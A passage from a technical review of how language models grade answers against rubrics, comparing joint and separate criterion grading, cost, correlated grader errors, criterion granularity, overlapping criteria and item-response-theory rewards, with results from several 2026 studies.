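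SARA has two practical drawbacks. Trained graders write longer analyses, which reduces the savings from joint grading. Qwen3-32B's average HealthBench reply grew from 466 to 762 tokens. SARA also requires splitting the grader's reply into one piece per criterion, which is hard when a model reasons at length before answering and moves back and forth between criteria. When Qwen3-14B graded this way, full agreement on ResearchQA rose only from 0.22 to 0.29. This is a serious limitation because many current graders are reasoning models.

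### Separate verdicts are a reference point

SARA treats the separate verdict as the one to imitate. The interference study supports this choice by citing the stability of separate verdicts from run to run, but notes that they can be wrong and that grading related criteria together may provide useful context. Its method can't distinguish helpful context from harmful interference, so it trains the grader to ignore both.

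Grading criteria together could help when a reply gives the bleeding warning and then withdraws it. If the request also includes the penalty for telling the user that ibuprofen is safe, a grader that would have stopped at the warning may go on to look for the withdrawal and reconsider its first verdict. The joint verdict would then be better than the separate one.

The study's own figures give some reason for caution. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3 percent of verdicts when it graded jointly and 72.9 percent when it graded separately. Llama-3.1-8B also agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often in joint mode, while the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly less often. After SARA training, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell to 73.1 percent in joint mode and 70.6 percent in separate mode. GPT-4.1 is only another grader, so these comparisons don't show which verdicts were correct.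 Finding that out requires comparing both modes with human judgments.

### What joint grading does to cost and accuracy

Rao and Callison-Burch made that comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026). They took 1,021 pieces of work from seven benchmarks with human judgments, including chemistry answers, HealthBench replies, essays by language learners and chatbot dialogues. They arranged these in nine panels, two with met-or-unmet criteria and seven mostly with graded scales. Each piece of work needed one verdict per criterion, for a total of 5,003 verdicts.

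Three inexpensive language models graded everything in both modes. Separate grading took 5,003 requests, and joint grading took 1,021. Rao and Callison-Burch also repeated about a tenth of the joint requests to see how much verdicts vary when the grading mode stays the same.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of separate grading | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
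| Cost of joint grading | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Separate cost divided by joint cost | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
| Verdicts that differed between modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when joint grading was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Change in accuracy under joint grading, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

Separate grading needed almost five times as many requests but cost less than twice as much. Most of the cost came from the text the graders wrote, and they had to reason about and explain every criterion in either mode. Providers also charge less for opening text that many requests share, such as the grading instructions. Without that discount, separate grading with Luna would have cost 2.36 times as much as joint grading. DeepSeek's cost ratio is less reliable because the service that routed its requests used different providers on the two dates. At DeepSeek's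 list prices, the ratio would have been 1.56.

The ratio depends on the length of the rubric. For Gemini it was 1.33 on the HealthBench sample, which had about two criteria per reply, and 2.47 on whole dialogues with ten criteria each. It also depends on the order of the prompt. These requests put the criterion before the conversation and answer, so the provider couldn't reuse that text from one criterion to the next. A developer who puts the conversation and answer first might pay considerably less for separate grading.

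Grading criteria together rather than separately had a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy. Across 27 comparisons (three graders on nine panels), joint grading raised accuracy in 13, lowered it in 11 and left it the same in 3. Only two changes remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, both on the learners' essays, where Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini gained 6.1. The clearest losses were 5.3 points for Luna on answers to questions from a Reddit forum and 4.5 points for Gemini on assistant replies, but the evidence for them is weaker.

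Luna's improvement on the essays may come largely from more lenient grading. Its accuracy in separate grading was only 14.1 percent because it scored the essays 1.28 levels lower than the human raters on average, and joint grading reduced this gap to 1.05 levels. Joint grading also raised Luna's accuracy on syntax from 13.2 to 30.6 percent but lowered its accuracy on cohesion from 44.6 to 32.6 percent. Without the essays, the overall changes were −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all small enough to be due to chance.

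These results are compatible with the interference study. Joint grading changed more verdicts than a repeated run did. On the same pieces of work, the difference was 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The two modes ran eight days apart, so silent updates to the models could account for some of it. But joint grading corrected roughly as many verdicts as it made wrong. A developer who measures only agreement between the modes can't see this, and may spend money to preserve separate verdicts that were no better than the joint ones.

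The HealthBench result is the most relevant to medical rubrics, and no grader's accuracy changed by more than half a point there. But each reply had only two criteria, which made it an easy test of joint grading. The result doesn't show what would happen with the 30 criteria per case in Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark.

### Errors that separate grading leaves in place

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly asked whether a cheaper kind of grader, the decision model, could replace language models. A decision model receives a question and a fixed set of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. They tested two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Because these models work so differently from graders that reason in words, they might make different mistakes, and each kind could then catch the other's errors.

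To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong answers that Jev gave most confidently on each of the seven panels with graded scales, 84 in all. The three language models had each graded the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, since graders that are all too strict will often choose the same low score. To estimate how much, they measured how often each model gave that wrong answer on other work with the same criterion and the same correct score, which predicted 50.3 percent. For Decider's most confident errors, the observed rate was 86.5 percent and the expected rate was 47.9 percent.

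Joint grading made almost no difference. When the language models graded the criteria together, they repeated 96.8 percent of Jev's confident errors. The presence of the other criteria therefore doesn't cause these errors. Taking the middle verdict of three language models didn't help either, and was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader.

Some of these errors may come from disagreement among people. On the panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items on which the raters disagreed, where a grader can be "wrong" for siding with the minority. Other possible causes are conventions that the human raters knew but nobody wrote into the criteria, and training data the models share. The study can't separate these causes.

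A second kind of error is that a grader can still favor its own answers when it grades one criterion at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied this with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions, such as "no commas", a program can check. The paper measured how often graders mistakenly passed criteria that an answer had failed. Grading one criterion at a time, Qwen3-235B made this mistake at 1.30 times the rate for its own answers as for those of unrelated models.

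They compared four ways of grading:

- The grader judges one criterion per request.
- The grader judges all the criteria in one request.
- In direct scoring, the grader reads all the criteria and reports only the fraction that the answer meets.
- In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers and picks the better one.

Favoritism was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other three. Grading with separate verdicts was not clearly better than direct scoring. Between the two rubric modes, favoritism was slightly stronger when the grader saw one criterion at a time. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a model to explain away its own failure, but this is a guess. To save money, they ran the full comparison only on open models, so it doesn't cover GPT-5 or the Claude models.

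The same study found that graders shared errors on criteria that leave no room for human disagreement. It used IFEval instructions that every model's answer had failed, so the only correct verdict was "unmet". Five graders from different model families still agreed more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.308. Since the correct verdict never varied, this agreement must have come from wrongly passing the same answers. A majority vote of several graders reduced favoritism but didn't eliminate it, partly because of these shared mistakes.

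### When each mode is defensible

Separate grading is better when verdicts must stay valid as the rubric changes. If a benchmark's developers delete criterion C, they can keep separate verdicts on A, B and D. Under joint grading, those verdicts might have been different without C, so strictly the developers would have to grade every answer again. For the same reason, separate grading is better for comparing verdicts on one criterion across different rubrics. It is also safer with small models such as Llama-3.1-8B, whose two sets of HealthBench verdicts matched completely in only 8 percent of conversations. With short rubrics, it takes only modestly more compute.

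Joint grading is reasonable when a developer has a capable grader, a long rubric and a great many answers to get through, as in training. Training usually compares several answers to the same question under the same rubric. If the presence of A makes the grader a little stricter about D for all of them, the ranking doesn't change. Interference that affects some answers more than others does change it, so the order of the criteria should at least be the same for every answer in the comparison. (Some training systems ask for one overall reward from a grader that has read the whole rubric, which leaves no individual verdicts to check.)

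A developer can find out which mode is more accurate for a particular rubric without labeling every verdict. If the modes disagree on 11 percent of 500 verdicts in a trial, an expert needs to judge only those 55, because both modes give the same answer on the other 445. Running each mode a second time would show how many of the 55 disagreements come from ordinary variation between runs. If the expert sides with each mode about equally often, the cheaper one is good enough.

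If the expert finds that joint grading is better on some criteria because the grader needed context from the rest of the list, the author can often add that context to those criteria and go back to separate grading.

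## Whether finer criteria make graders more consistent

Separate grading stops criteria from affecting one another's verdicts, but each verdict can still be wrong. A long list of small criteria may reduce the effect of these mistakes. With 20 criteria, one wrong verdict moves the score only a little, and some of the mistakes should cancel. This works less well if the grader's mistakes tend to occur together.

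### Why averaging reduces noise

Take a score that is the plain average of K verdicts. Each verdict has an error, the difference between it and the correct verdict. If the errors all have the same variance, and r is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria, then

**variance of the average error = variance of one error × (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K**

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the errors, which gives K terms for single errors and K(K − 1) terms for pairs. Each pair term contributes r times as much as a single-error term. Averaging divides the total by K². The table gives the share of the original variance that remains.

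| Number of criteria | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Using 20 criteria cuts the variance to a twentieth if their errors are independent, but only to about a third if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the same reduction as about three independent criteria would give. Adding another 80 criteria would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below its original value times the correlation.

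A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Sunkavalli measured halo as this kind of correlation between errors, and the median was about 0.3 when the cheaper essay graders scored all the competencies together. Scoring them separately lowered the correlation to 0.16, and at that level averaging 20 verdicts would leave a fifth of the variance.

Unequal weights also reduce the benefit. The warfarin rubric has weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so even with independent errors it would leave 30% of the variance, compared with 25% for four equal weights.

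Averaging scores across criteria does not correct an error that runs in the same direction on every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports by OpenAI's research agent on 65 questions, using 931 criteria written by AI researchers. The agent's average score was 0.62 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded it and 0.77 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Using many criteria did not remove the difference because Gemini was more lenient throughout.

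When one grader is run several times, its errors are usually highly correlated. A grader that misreads an answer will often misread it the same way again, and then averaging the runs adds little. Rao and Callison-Burch tested repeated runs on CHARM-100, their set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Combining three or five runs raised the share of verdicts that matched the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. They tested each setup only once, so the small differences may be chance.

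### Three meanings of granularity

People who call a rubric "fine-grained" may mean any of these:

- It has more criteria, so each covers less.
- Each criterion has more points on its scale, such as 1 to 5 instead of met or unmet.
- The grader splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one.

The variance formula describes the effect of changing the number of criteria. Using a longer scale adds no verdicts to the average, and it gives graders more ways to disagree about each verdict.

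In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of possible labels affects the grading of students' short answers to science questions. The dataset labels answers in three ways, with two, three or five possible labels. Qwen 2.5-72B matched the human label 76 percent of the time with two labels but only 57 percent with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The model was usually too generous and often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct.

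The five labels are categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not steps from bad to good, so the grader had to identify what was wrong with an answer as well as judge how bad it was. The result therefore doesn't quite show that a longer scale is harder to use.

The graded criteria in CHARM-100 are closer to a true scale. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87 percent of verdicts about factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion. On the four graded criteria, which include helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly on only 38 to 58 percent of verdicts but was within one step on 85 to 93 percent. Exact agreement makes these criteria look worse than they are. On naturalness, a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less than larger errors was 0.72, so the grader was fairly good at telling natural replies from stilted ones. A met-or-unmet criterion would have made exact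 agreement easier, but would have discarded the difference between a slightly stilted reply and a very stilted one.

### General criteria and criteria for one question

HealthBench's developers sorted its material at several levels of detail, which allows a direct comparison. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, had Qwen models of various sizes choose the better of two answers to HealthBench questions in four ways:

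- with no rubric, giving each answer a single score
- with five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- with 37 more specific criteria that many questions share
- with the criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question

The graders checked one criterion at a time. They picked the right answer most often with the physicians' criteria for the question, but they were also more accurate with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Broad criteria worked less well partly because both answers often met them, which left many ties.

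A typical HealthBench conversation has 11 criteria of its own. If the graders applied the whole shared list to every question, the shorter list produced the best results. The improvement would then come from how well the criteria fit the question rather than from how many there were.

The test was also easy for specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers. To produce the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein gave another Qwen model the question together with rubrics from other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those rubrics. An answer about back pain that tries to satisfy a rubric about childbirth will fail most of the criteria in a rubric about back pain, yet it may still seem accurate and well written. The result is therefore weak evidence about comparisons between two answers that both address the question, which are the comparisons that matter in training. Even the physicians'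 answers earned only 0.37 of the available points under the physicians' criteria, so they were good mainly in comparison with the bad ones.

Dhole and Agichtein also had Qwen3-14B write rubrics, and found that it wrote poor ones without examples. Physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under these rubrics. One rubric they print, for a woman in labor at a rural health post, suggests a reason. It has five criteria worth a total of 17 points and five worth a total of −17. The negative ones describe good behavior, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". A grader that follows the scoring rule deducts points when an answer meets them, so an answer that does everything right scores zero. Each of these criteria is still specific, and two graders could easily agree on whether an answer meets it.

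When Dhole and Agichtein showed the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the rubrics it wrote produced scores closer to those from the physicians' rubrics, and the rank correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.55. The new rubrics also contained more near-duplicates, such as one criterion that rewards advice to transfer the patient and another that penalizes leaving it out.

### Dividing criteria and discarding the bad ones

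Shen and colleagues combine division with a way of rejecting bad criteria. Their system, which runs separately for each question, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and some sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. It divides any criterion that too many of the answers meet.
3. A first filter discards criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a stronger model's. The weak model is Llama 3 8B and the strong one is GPT-4o.
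4. A second filter, another request to a language model, discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The system repeats the division and filtering until it has rejected a set number of proposals, then sets the weights.

On one test, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

They compare this to a doctor working out a diagnosis. A positive test for inflammation could mean an infection, an autoimmune disease or a cancer, so the doctor orders narrower tests to tell these apart. A good doctor also knows that two markers of inflammation are not independent pieces of evidence.

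The mathematical justification concerns a rubric that has to pick the better of two answers. A criterion's edge is how far its verdict leans, on average, toward the better answer. Under some assumptions about the errors, Shen and colleagues show that

**chance of picking the worse answer ≤ exp(−½ × (weighted sum of edges)² / variance of the weighted errors)**

If all criteria have the same edge, weight and error variance, the fraction in this expression grows in proportion to K / (1 + (K − 1) × r), the number of independent verdicts equivalent to K correlated ones. Splitting a criterion therefore helps when each piece has its own edge and its errors are largely independent of the other pieces' errors. A piece with no edge adds only noise, and a piece with a negative edge shifts the score toward the worse answer. The filters are meant to remove both kinds of pieces.

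Shen and colleagues tested the system on two collections of answer pairs. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. PPE contains about 10,200 pairs in which a person had chosen the better answer. The table shows how often each grader picked the better answer.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
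|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Divided and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Divided and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the question alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6 to 42.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria add noise or distract the grader. Ties could also have contributed, since an answer is preferred only if its rubric score is strictly higher.

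For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, letting the rubric's author see sample answers accounted for most of the recovery, adding 23.9 points. Dividing and filtering the criteria then added 3.2 points with equal weights, or 6.5 with adjusted weights. In the other three columns, rubrics written with sample answers still did slightly worse than no rubric, and only the divided and filtered rubrics did better.

This is the best evidence here that finer criteria can improve a grader, but the comparison changes both the division and the filters, so it can't show that division alone would have helped. The theory gives a reason to doubt that it would, because unfiltered pieces may do no better than chance. The first filter also assumes that GPT-4o's answers are better in every respect that matters, so it would discard a sound criterion on which the weaker model happened to do well.

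### Splitting the answer into claims

Fact-checking methods such as FActScore divide the answer into parts, rather than the grading standard. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether dividing the answer makes a grader more accurate. Each grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and classified the candidate as fully, partially or not at all supported by the reference. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

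Zhang compared four prompts with equally detailed instructions. The first told the grader to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. The second was holistic: it listed what to consider, including correctness and completeness, and told the grader not to split anything. The third told the grader to split the reference and check that the candidate covered each part. The fourth asked for both kinds of splitting.

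The questions came from three datasets. In TruthfulQA, the wrong answers are popular misconceptions. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several interpretations, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers. For ASQA and QAMPARI, Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping only half of the answer set. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy.

| Prompt | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
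|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 97.8 | 56.5 | 92.8 |
| Holistic | 96.8 | 72.0 | 99.8 |
| Split the reference | 97.3 | 93.3 | 99.5 |
| Split both | 98.0 | 80.3 | 98.8 |

The holistic prompt did better than splitting the candidate on ASQA and QAMPARI with all four graders Zhang tried, and it used fewer tokens. Splitting the candidate did slightly better on TruthfulQA, though the difference was statistically significant for only two graders.

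This is probably because a list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer left out. When GPT-4.1 split the candidate answer into claims, it recognized only 16 percent of the incomplete ASQA answers, since every claim it checked was true. When it split the reference answer instead, it recognized 87 percent. The prompt for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness, but a version that did was no better on a small sample.

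A rubric resembles the prompt that splits the reference, because its author lists what a good answer should contain and the grader looks for each item. Zhang's results are therefore not evidence against rubrics. They suggest that when completeness matters, an author should divide the standard rather than the answer. On ASQA, splitting the reference beat the holistic prompt by 12.5 to 21.3 points with the three graders tested with it, and used 28 to 29 percent more tokens.

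The ranking of the methods may depend on whether an answer must be complete to be accepted. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that had been marked incomplete when the dataset was built. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution but not the date Congress passed it. With the hand labels, splitting the candidate came first and splitting the reference came last for all three graders. The differences were only a few answers, and one person supplied the labels, but the reversal makes sense because a grader that is good at noticing omissions scores worse when the omissions don't matter.

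The same thing happened when Zhang had language models write full answers to 50 ASQA questions. Graders that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 percent of them as complete. Some answers probably were incomplete, but HealthBench's physicians had a similar problem when their short answers left much of the rubric uncovered.

### Narrow questions and one overall question

If small criteria are easier to judge, graders should agree more about particular qualities than about which answer is better overall. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50,013 pairs of answers and 21 language models. Each model said which answer was better overall. It also compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy, with a separate request for each attribute.

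The models answered every attribute question twice, with the order of the two answers being compared swapped the second time. Cao and colleagues' "stable protocol" counts a comparison only if the model picked the same answer both times. They excluded two small models that mostly chose whichever answer came second, and the table shows how often pairs of the remaining models agreed.

| | Overall preference | All 87 attributes | 20 most reliable attributes |
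|---|---|---|---|
| Stable comparisons only | 77.1 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| First reading only | 76.7 | 76.5 | 81.0 |

With the stable protocol, the models agreed far more about attributes than about overall preference, but on a single reading they did not. The models had answered the overall question only once, so the protocol filtered unstable verdicts from the attributes but not from the overall preferences. Both models in a pair gave a stable verdict on only about 30 percent of the attribute comparisons.

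Some comparisons were missing because a model saw no difference, and two models can also disagree about whether there is one. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear difference" as a third verdict, models agreed more on overall preference (kappa 0.49) than on attributes (0.43). A rubric's grader has to return a verdict on every criterion and usually reads each answer once, so the results from a single reading are the better guide to what a rubric would achieve.

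The average also hides large differences between attributes. When two of the 21 models preferred different answers, they still agreed 92 percent of the time about which was more harmful, but only 64 percent of the time about which was more factually accurate. A narrow criterion can still be hard to judge. "Gives the correct dose" is narrower than "is a good answer", but a grader needs to know the correct dose to apply it reliably.

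The study does support a different argument for rubrics, which is that fixed weights remove one source of disagreement. Cao and colleagues found that when two models had stable verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still preferred different answers 14.5 percent of the time, apparently because they weighted the attributes differently. Under a rubric with fixed weights, the same verdicts always produce the same score. The weights can also be fitted to reference labels. When Cao and colleagues did this, keeping each model's attribute verdicts unchanged, average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent.

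Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to compare pairs of answers on specific attributes and to say which answer they preferred overall. Agreement was 92 percent on the attributes and 62 percent on overall preferences. But the people judged only 23 pairs, on two or three attributes each, and the researchers had chosen 21 of those pairs because the models disagreed about which answer was better overall. On the two control pairs, everyone who expressed a preference chose the same answer, and agreement about attributes was lower, at 85 percent. People can evidently agree about two answers' qualities and still prefer different answers, but the sample is too small and selective to show that narrow questions are easier for people in general.

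### Strong and weak graders

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared people's verdicts on 940 criteria with those of language models of different sizes. Agreement (kappa) was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.74 for one with 30 billion, and between 0.74 and 0.80 for larger models up to 235 billion. Li and colleagues conclude that a grader needs a minimum level of ability, beyond which size hardly matters. The small model they list is from an older generation than the larger ones, which may explain part of the gap.

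Capable graders can still disagree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch's two graders gave the same verdict on 78.5 percent of criteria for the research reports, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 14 to 15 percent of criteria about listing things or going into depth, but on 28 percent of those about critical analysis. Clinicians similarly agreed more about crisis resources than about compassion.

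Developers sometimes say that weak graders in particular need fine criteria. Dhole and Agichtein describe one basis for this claim, a method called RocketEval in which small models come close to human preferences by answering a checklist of questions about a text. The idea is plausible because a small model may be able to find a sentence about bleeding even if it can't weigh a whole medical reply.

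However, small criteria don't make a weak grader equal to a strong one. RubricHub's rubrics are detailed, with more than 30 criteria per question in medicine and writing, but the 7-billion-parameter model still lagged well behind. Grading criteria one at a time isn't enough either. Llama 3.1 8B did this on CHARM-100, with three graded examples to guide it, and its kappa was approximately zero. Voting over several runs didn't raise it noticeably. Some of the CHARM-100 criteria were broad, such as helpfulness, so finer ones might have done better.

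To test the claim properly, researchers would have weak and strong graders score the same answers with both coarse and fine rubrics, and check whether the weak graders gained more from the fine ones. Dhole and Agichtein ran roughly this experiment. The criteria written for each question performed better for Qwen models of several sizes, which suggests that stronger graders benefit from them too.

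### When agreement doesn't mean accuracy

A grader can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Deng and colleagues had Qwen grade each science answer ten times and, at their strictest setting, kept a label only if all ten runs gave it. With five possible labels, the runs were unanimous on 54 percent of the answers, and 36 percent of the unanimous labels were wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch traced confident errors across graders, which shows that different models can also share mistakes.

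Rewording a criterion because graders disagree about it may therefore lead them to agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five AI graders, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google. The graders scored news summaries from the SummEval dataset, medical replies from HealthBench and chatbot dialogues from the USR dataset, all of which people had already scored.

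For the summaries and dialogues, Claude Opus 5.5 first split the description of each quality, such as coherence, into smaller criteria. After the split, agreement among the graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell slightly on the summaries, from 0.577 to 0.556, and barely changed on the dialogues, from 0.659 to 0.663. The graders still gave one score for each quality, so the test measures how a divided description affects a grader's judgment but leaves out any effect of averaging many verdicts.

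The graders then gave a verdict on every small criterion for a set of practice items, and Han and Kim picked the criteria on which the graders disagreed most. Opus rewrote these using the disputed items and the graders' explanations, but no human scores. As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of the other criteria in the same way.

| | Original rubric | Disputed criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
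|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, agreement among graders | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| Summaries, agreement with people | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench, agreement among graders | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench, agreement with people | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Dialogues, agreement among graders | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Dialogues, agreement with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

The figures for agreement with people are rank correlations for the summaries and dialogues and macro F1 for HealthBench, so they can't be compared between datasets. On the summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria clearly brought the graders closer together, and the control did not. The rewriting brought the graders no closer to the human experts. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among graders nor agreement with people changed by more than chance could explain.

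Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor had to choose one reading of each ambiguous criterion without knowing which one the people had used. In all three datasets, graders agreed with people slightly less after the disputed criteria were rewritten than after the control edits. None of these differences was statistically clear, but they offer no support for using agreement among graders as a stand-in for accuracy.

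The HealthBench result is a weak test because the editor changed only 5 of the 34 general criteria, and those 5 applied to 15 percent of the items. Graders can also agree on a plain mistake, as they did on one criterion in a preliminary check. An answer passes this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim gave the graders a reply made up entirely of questions asking for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply should fail, then returned "true" for "criteria met". GPT-6 Luna also passed it. The criterion tests one thing, and a grader can check it from the text alone, but its negative wording makes it easy to return the opposite of the intended verdict.

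Other edits may improve accuracy more. Han and Kim cite Huynh and colleagues (2026), who found that in essay scoring and instruction following, representative examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to raise agreement between models and people, while more complex rubrics lowered it. When graders disagree about a criterion, Han and Kim recommend using the disagreement to find the ambiguous wording, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what it should mean.

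## Overlapping criteria and hidden weights

Grading each criterion separately keeps one verdict from affecting another, but a rubric can still reward the same thing twice even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the warfarin rubric contained both "advises asking the prescriber or pharmacist first" and "refers the user to a health professional". A single sentence advising the user to ask a pharmacist first would meet both criteria and earn two sets of points.

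### Local independence

Test designers have a precise version of the rule against overlap. Results on two physics questions are usually correlated across a class, because strong students tend to get both right. That is not a fault in the test. It is a fault if the results are still correlated among students of equal ability, as happens when the second question uses the answer to the first. A test has local independence if, once ability is fixed, the result on one item doesn't help to predict the result on another. For a rubric, the quality of the answer takes the place of the student's ability:

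**P(A and B both met | quality) = P(A met | quality) × P(B met | quality)**

Suppose half of middling answers mention the pharmacist. If the two criteria about professional advice were locally independent, about a quarter of middling answers would meet both. Because the criteria are near-copies, about half meet both and the rest meet neither.

Overlap gives the repeated topic extra weight and makes the total score noisier, much as correlated grading errors do. For example, if four equally weighted criteria are locally independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being met at a given quality, the variance of their average is 0.25 / 4, or 0.063. If two of them are copies, the variance rises to 0.094. Deleting one copy would reduce it to 0.083, even though only three criteria would remain. This noise comes from differences between answers of the same quality, so it remains even if the grader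 makes no mistakes.

### Item response theory as a reward

Item response theory estimates ability from the pattern of a person's results instead of adding up points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use it to turn rubric verdicts into a reward for training. Each criterion has a difficulty b, which is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination a, which is how sharply that chance rises with quality:

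**P(met) = Φ(a × (quality − b))**

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a discrimination of 1, an answer of quality 1 has an 84 percent chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty 0 and a 16 percent chance of meeting one of difficulty 2. If the first criterion had a discrimination of 2, the chance of meeting it would be 98 percent.

One step of training works as follows:

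1. A small network reads the question and the criteria and predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination.
2. The model in training writes eight answers, and GPT-5.5 gives a verdict on each criterion for each answer.
3. For each answer, a program finds the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, under the starting assumption that most answers are near average.
4. That estimate is the answer's reward.
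5. The new verdicts update the network, because criteria become easier to meet as the model improves.

Two answers with the same number of points can now get different rewards. If each meets two of three equally discriminating criteria, the one that meets the harder criteria gets more. Yazdani and colleagues prove that difficulty can also reverse the order of two answers, with an example in which an answer that meets only one very hard criterion gets more than one that meets two easier criteria. But the reversal in their example requires a criterion so hard that an average answer would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of meeting it. When criteria discriminate equally well, the method will therefore mostly break ties.

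With Qwen3.5-4B, models trained this way met an average of 75.1 percent of criteria across four datasets, versus 73.4 percent for those trained on the usual weighted sum. The method made almost no difference for two other models (−0.2 and +0.1 points). Each setup had a single training run, so some of the 1.7-point gain may be due to chance. The method may be more useful for reducing the amount of grading, because the same estimates show which criteria would be most informative about the current answers. When the system graded only the most informative half of the criteria, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained the usual way with every criterion graded.

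The method assumes local independence, so it treats each verdict as new evidence about quality. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate criteria don't each add new information, and they tested how far the assumption holds. The estimated quality accounted for 73 to 85 percent of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording. Among the most similar pairs, the share with leftover dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 points above the rate expected by chance, while among the least similar pairs it was within 0.7 points of that rate. Three near-copies would therefore still count as roughly three pieces of evidence, and they also count three times in the main outcome measure, the share of criteria met.

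The model also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on the choice of criteria by splitting each rubric randomly in half and ranking the same answers with each half. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.12 and 0.27 for weighted sums and between 0.25 and 0.28 for the new reward. Agreement may be low because eight answers from one model can be almost equally good, which makes any ranking unstable. But we would also expect low agreement if criteria in the same rubric measure different things, as a warning about bleeding and a kind tone surely do.

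*CalibratedRubric* (2026), which also applies item response theory to rubrics, names a standard check for local dependence, Yen's Q3. The researcher subtracts the model's predicted probability of "met" from each verdict, then correlates the remainders across pairs of criteria. A high correlation suggests that two criteria share something besides overall quality. The paper lists local dependence as a limitation because this check is not complete.

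### How splitting changes the weights

Overlap is one way for a topic to gain weight without anyone choosing to give it more. Splitting a criterion has the same effect even if the pieces don't overlap at all. If a rubric has n equally weighted criteria and the author divides one of them into k pieces, each worth as much as the original, that topic's share of the score rises from 1/n to

**k / (n + k − 1)**

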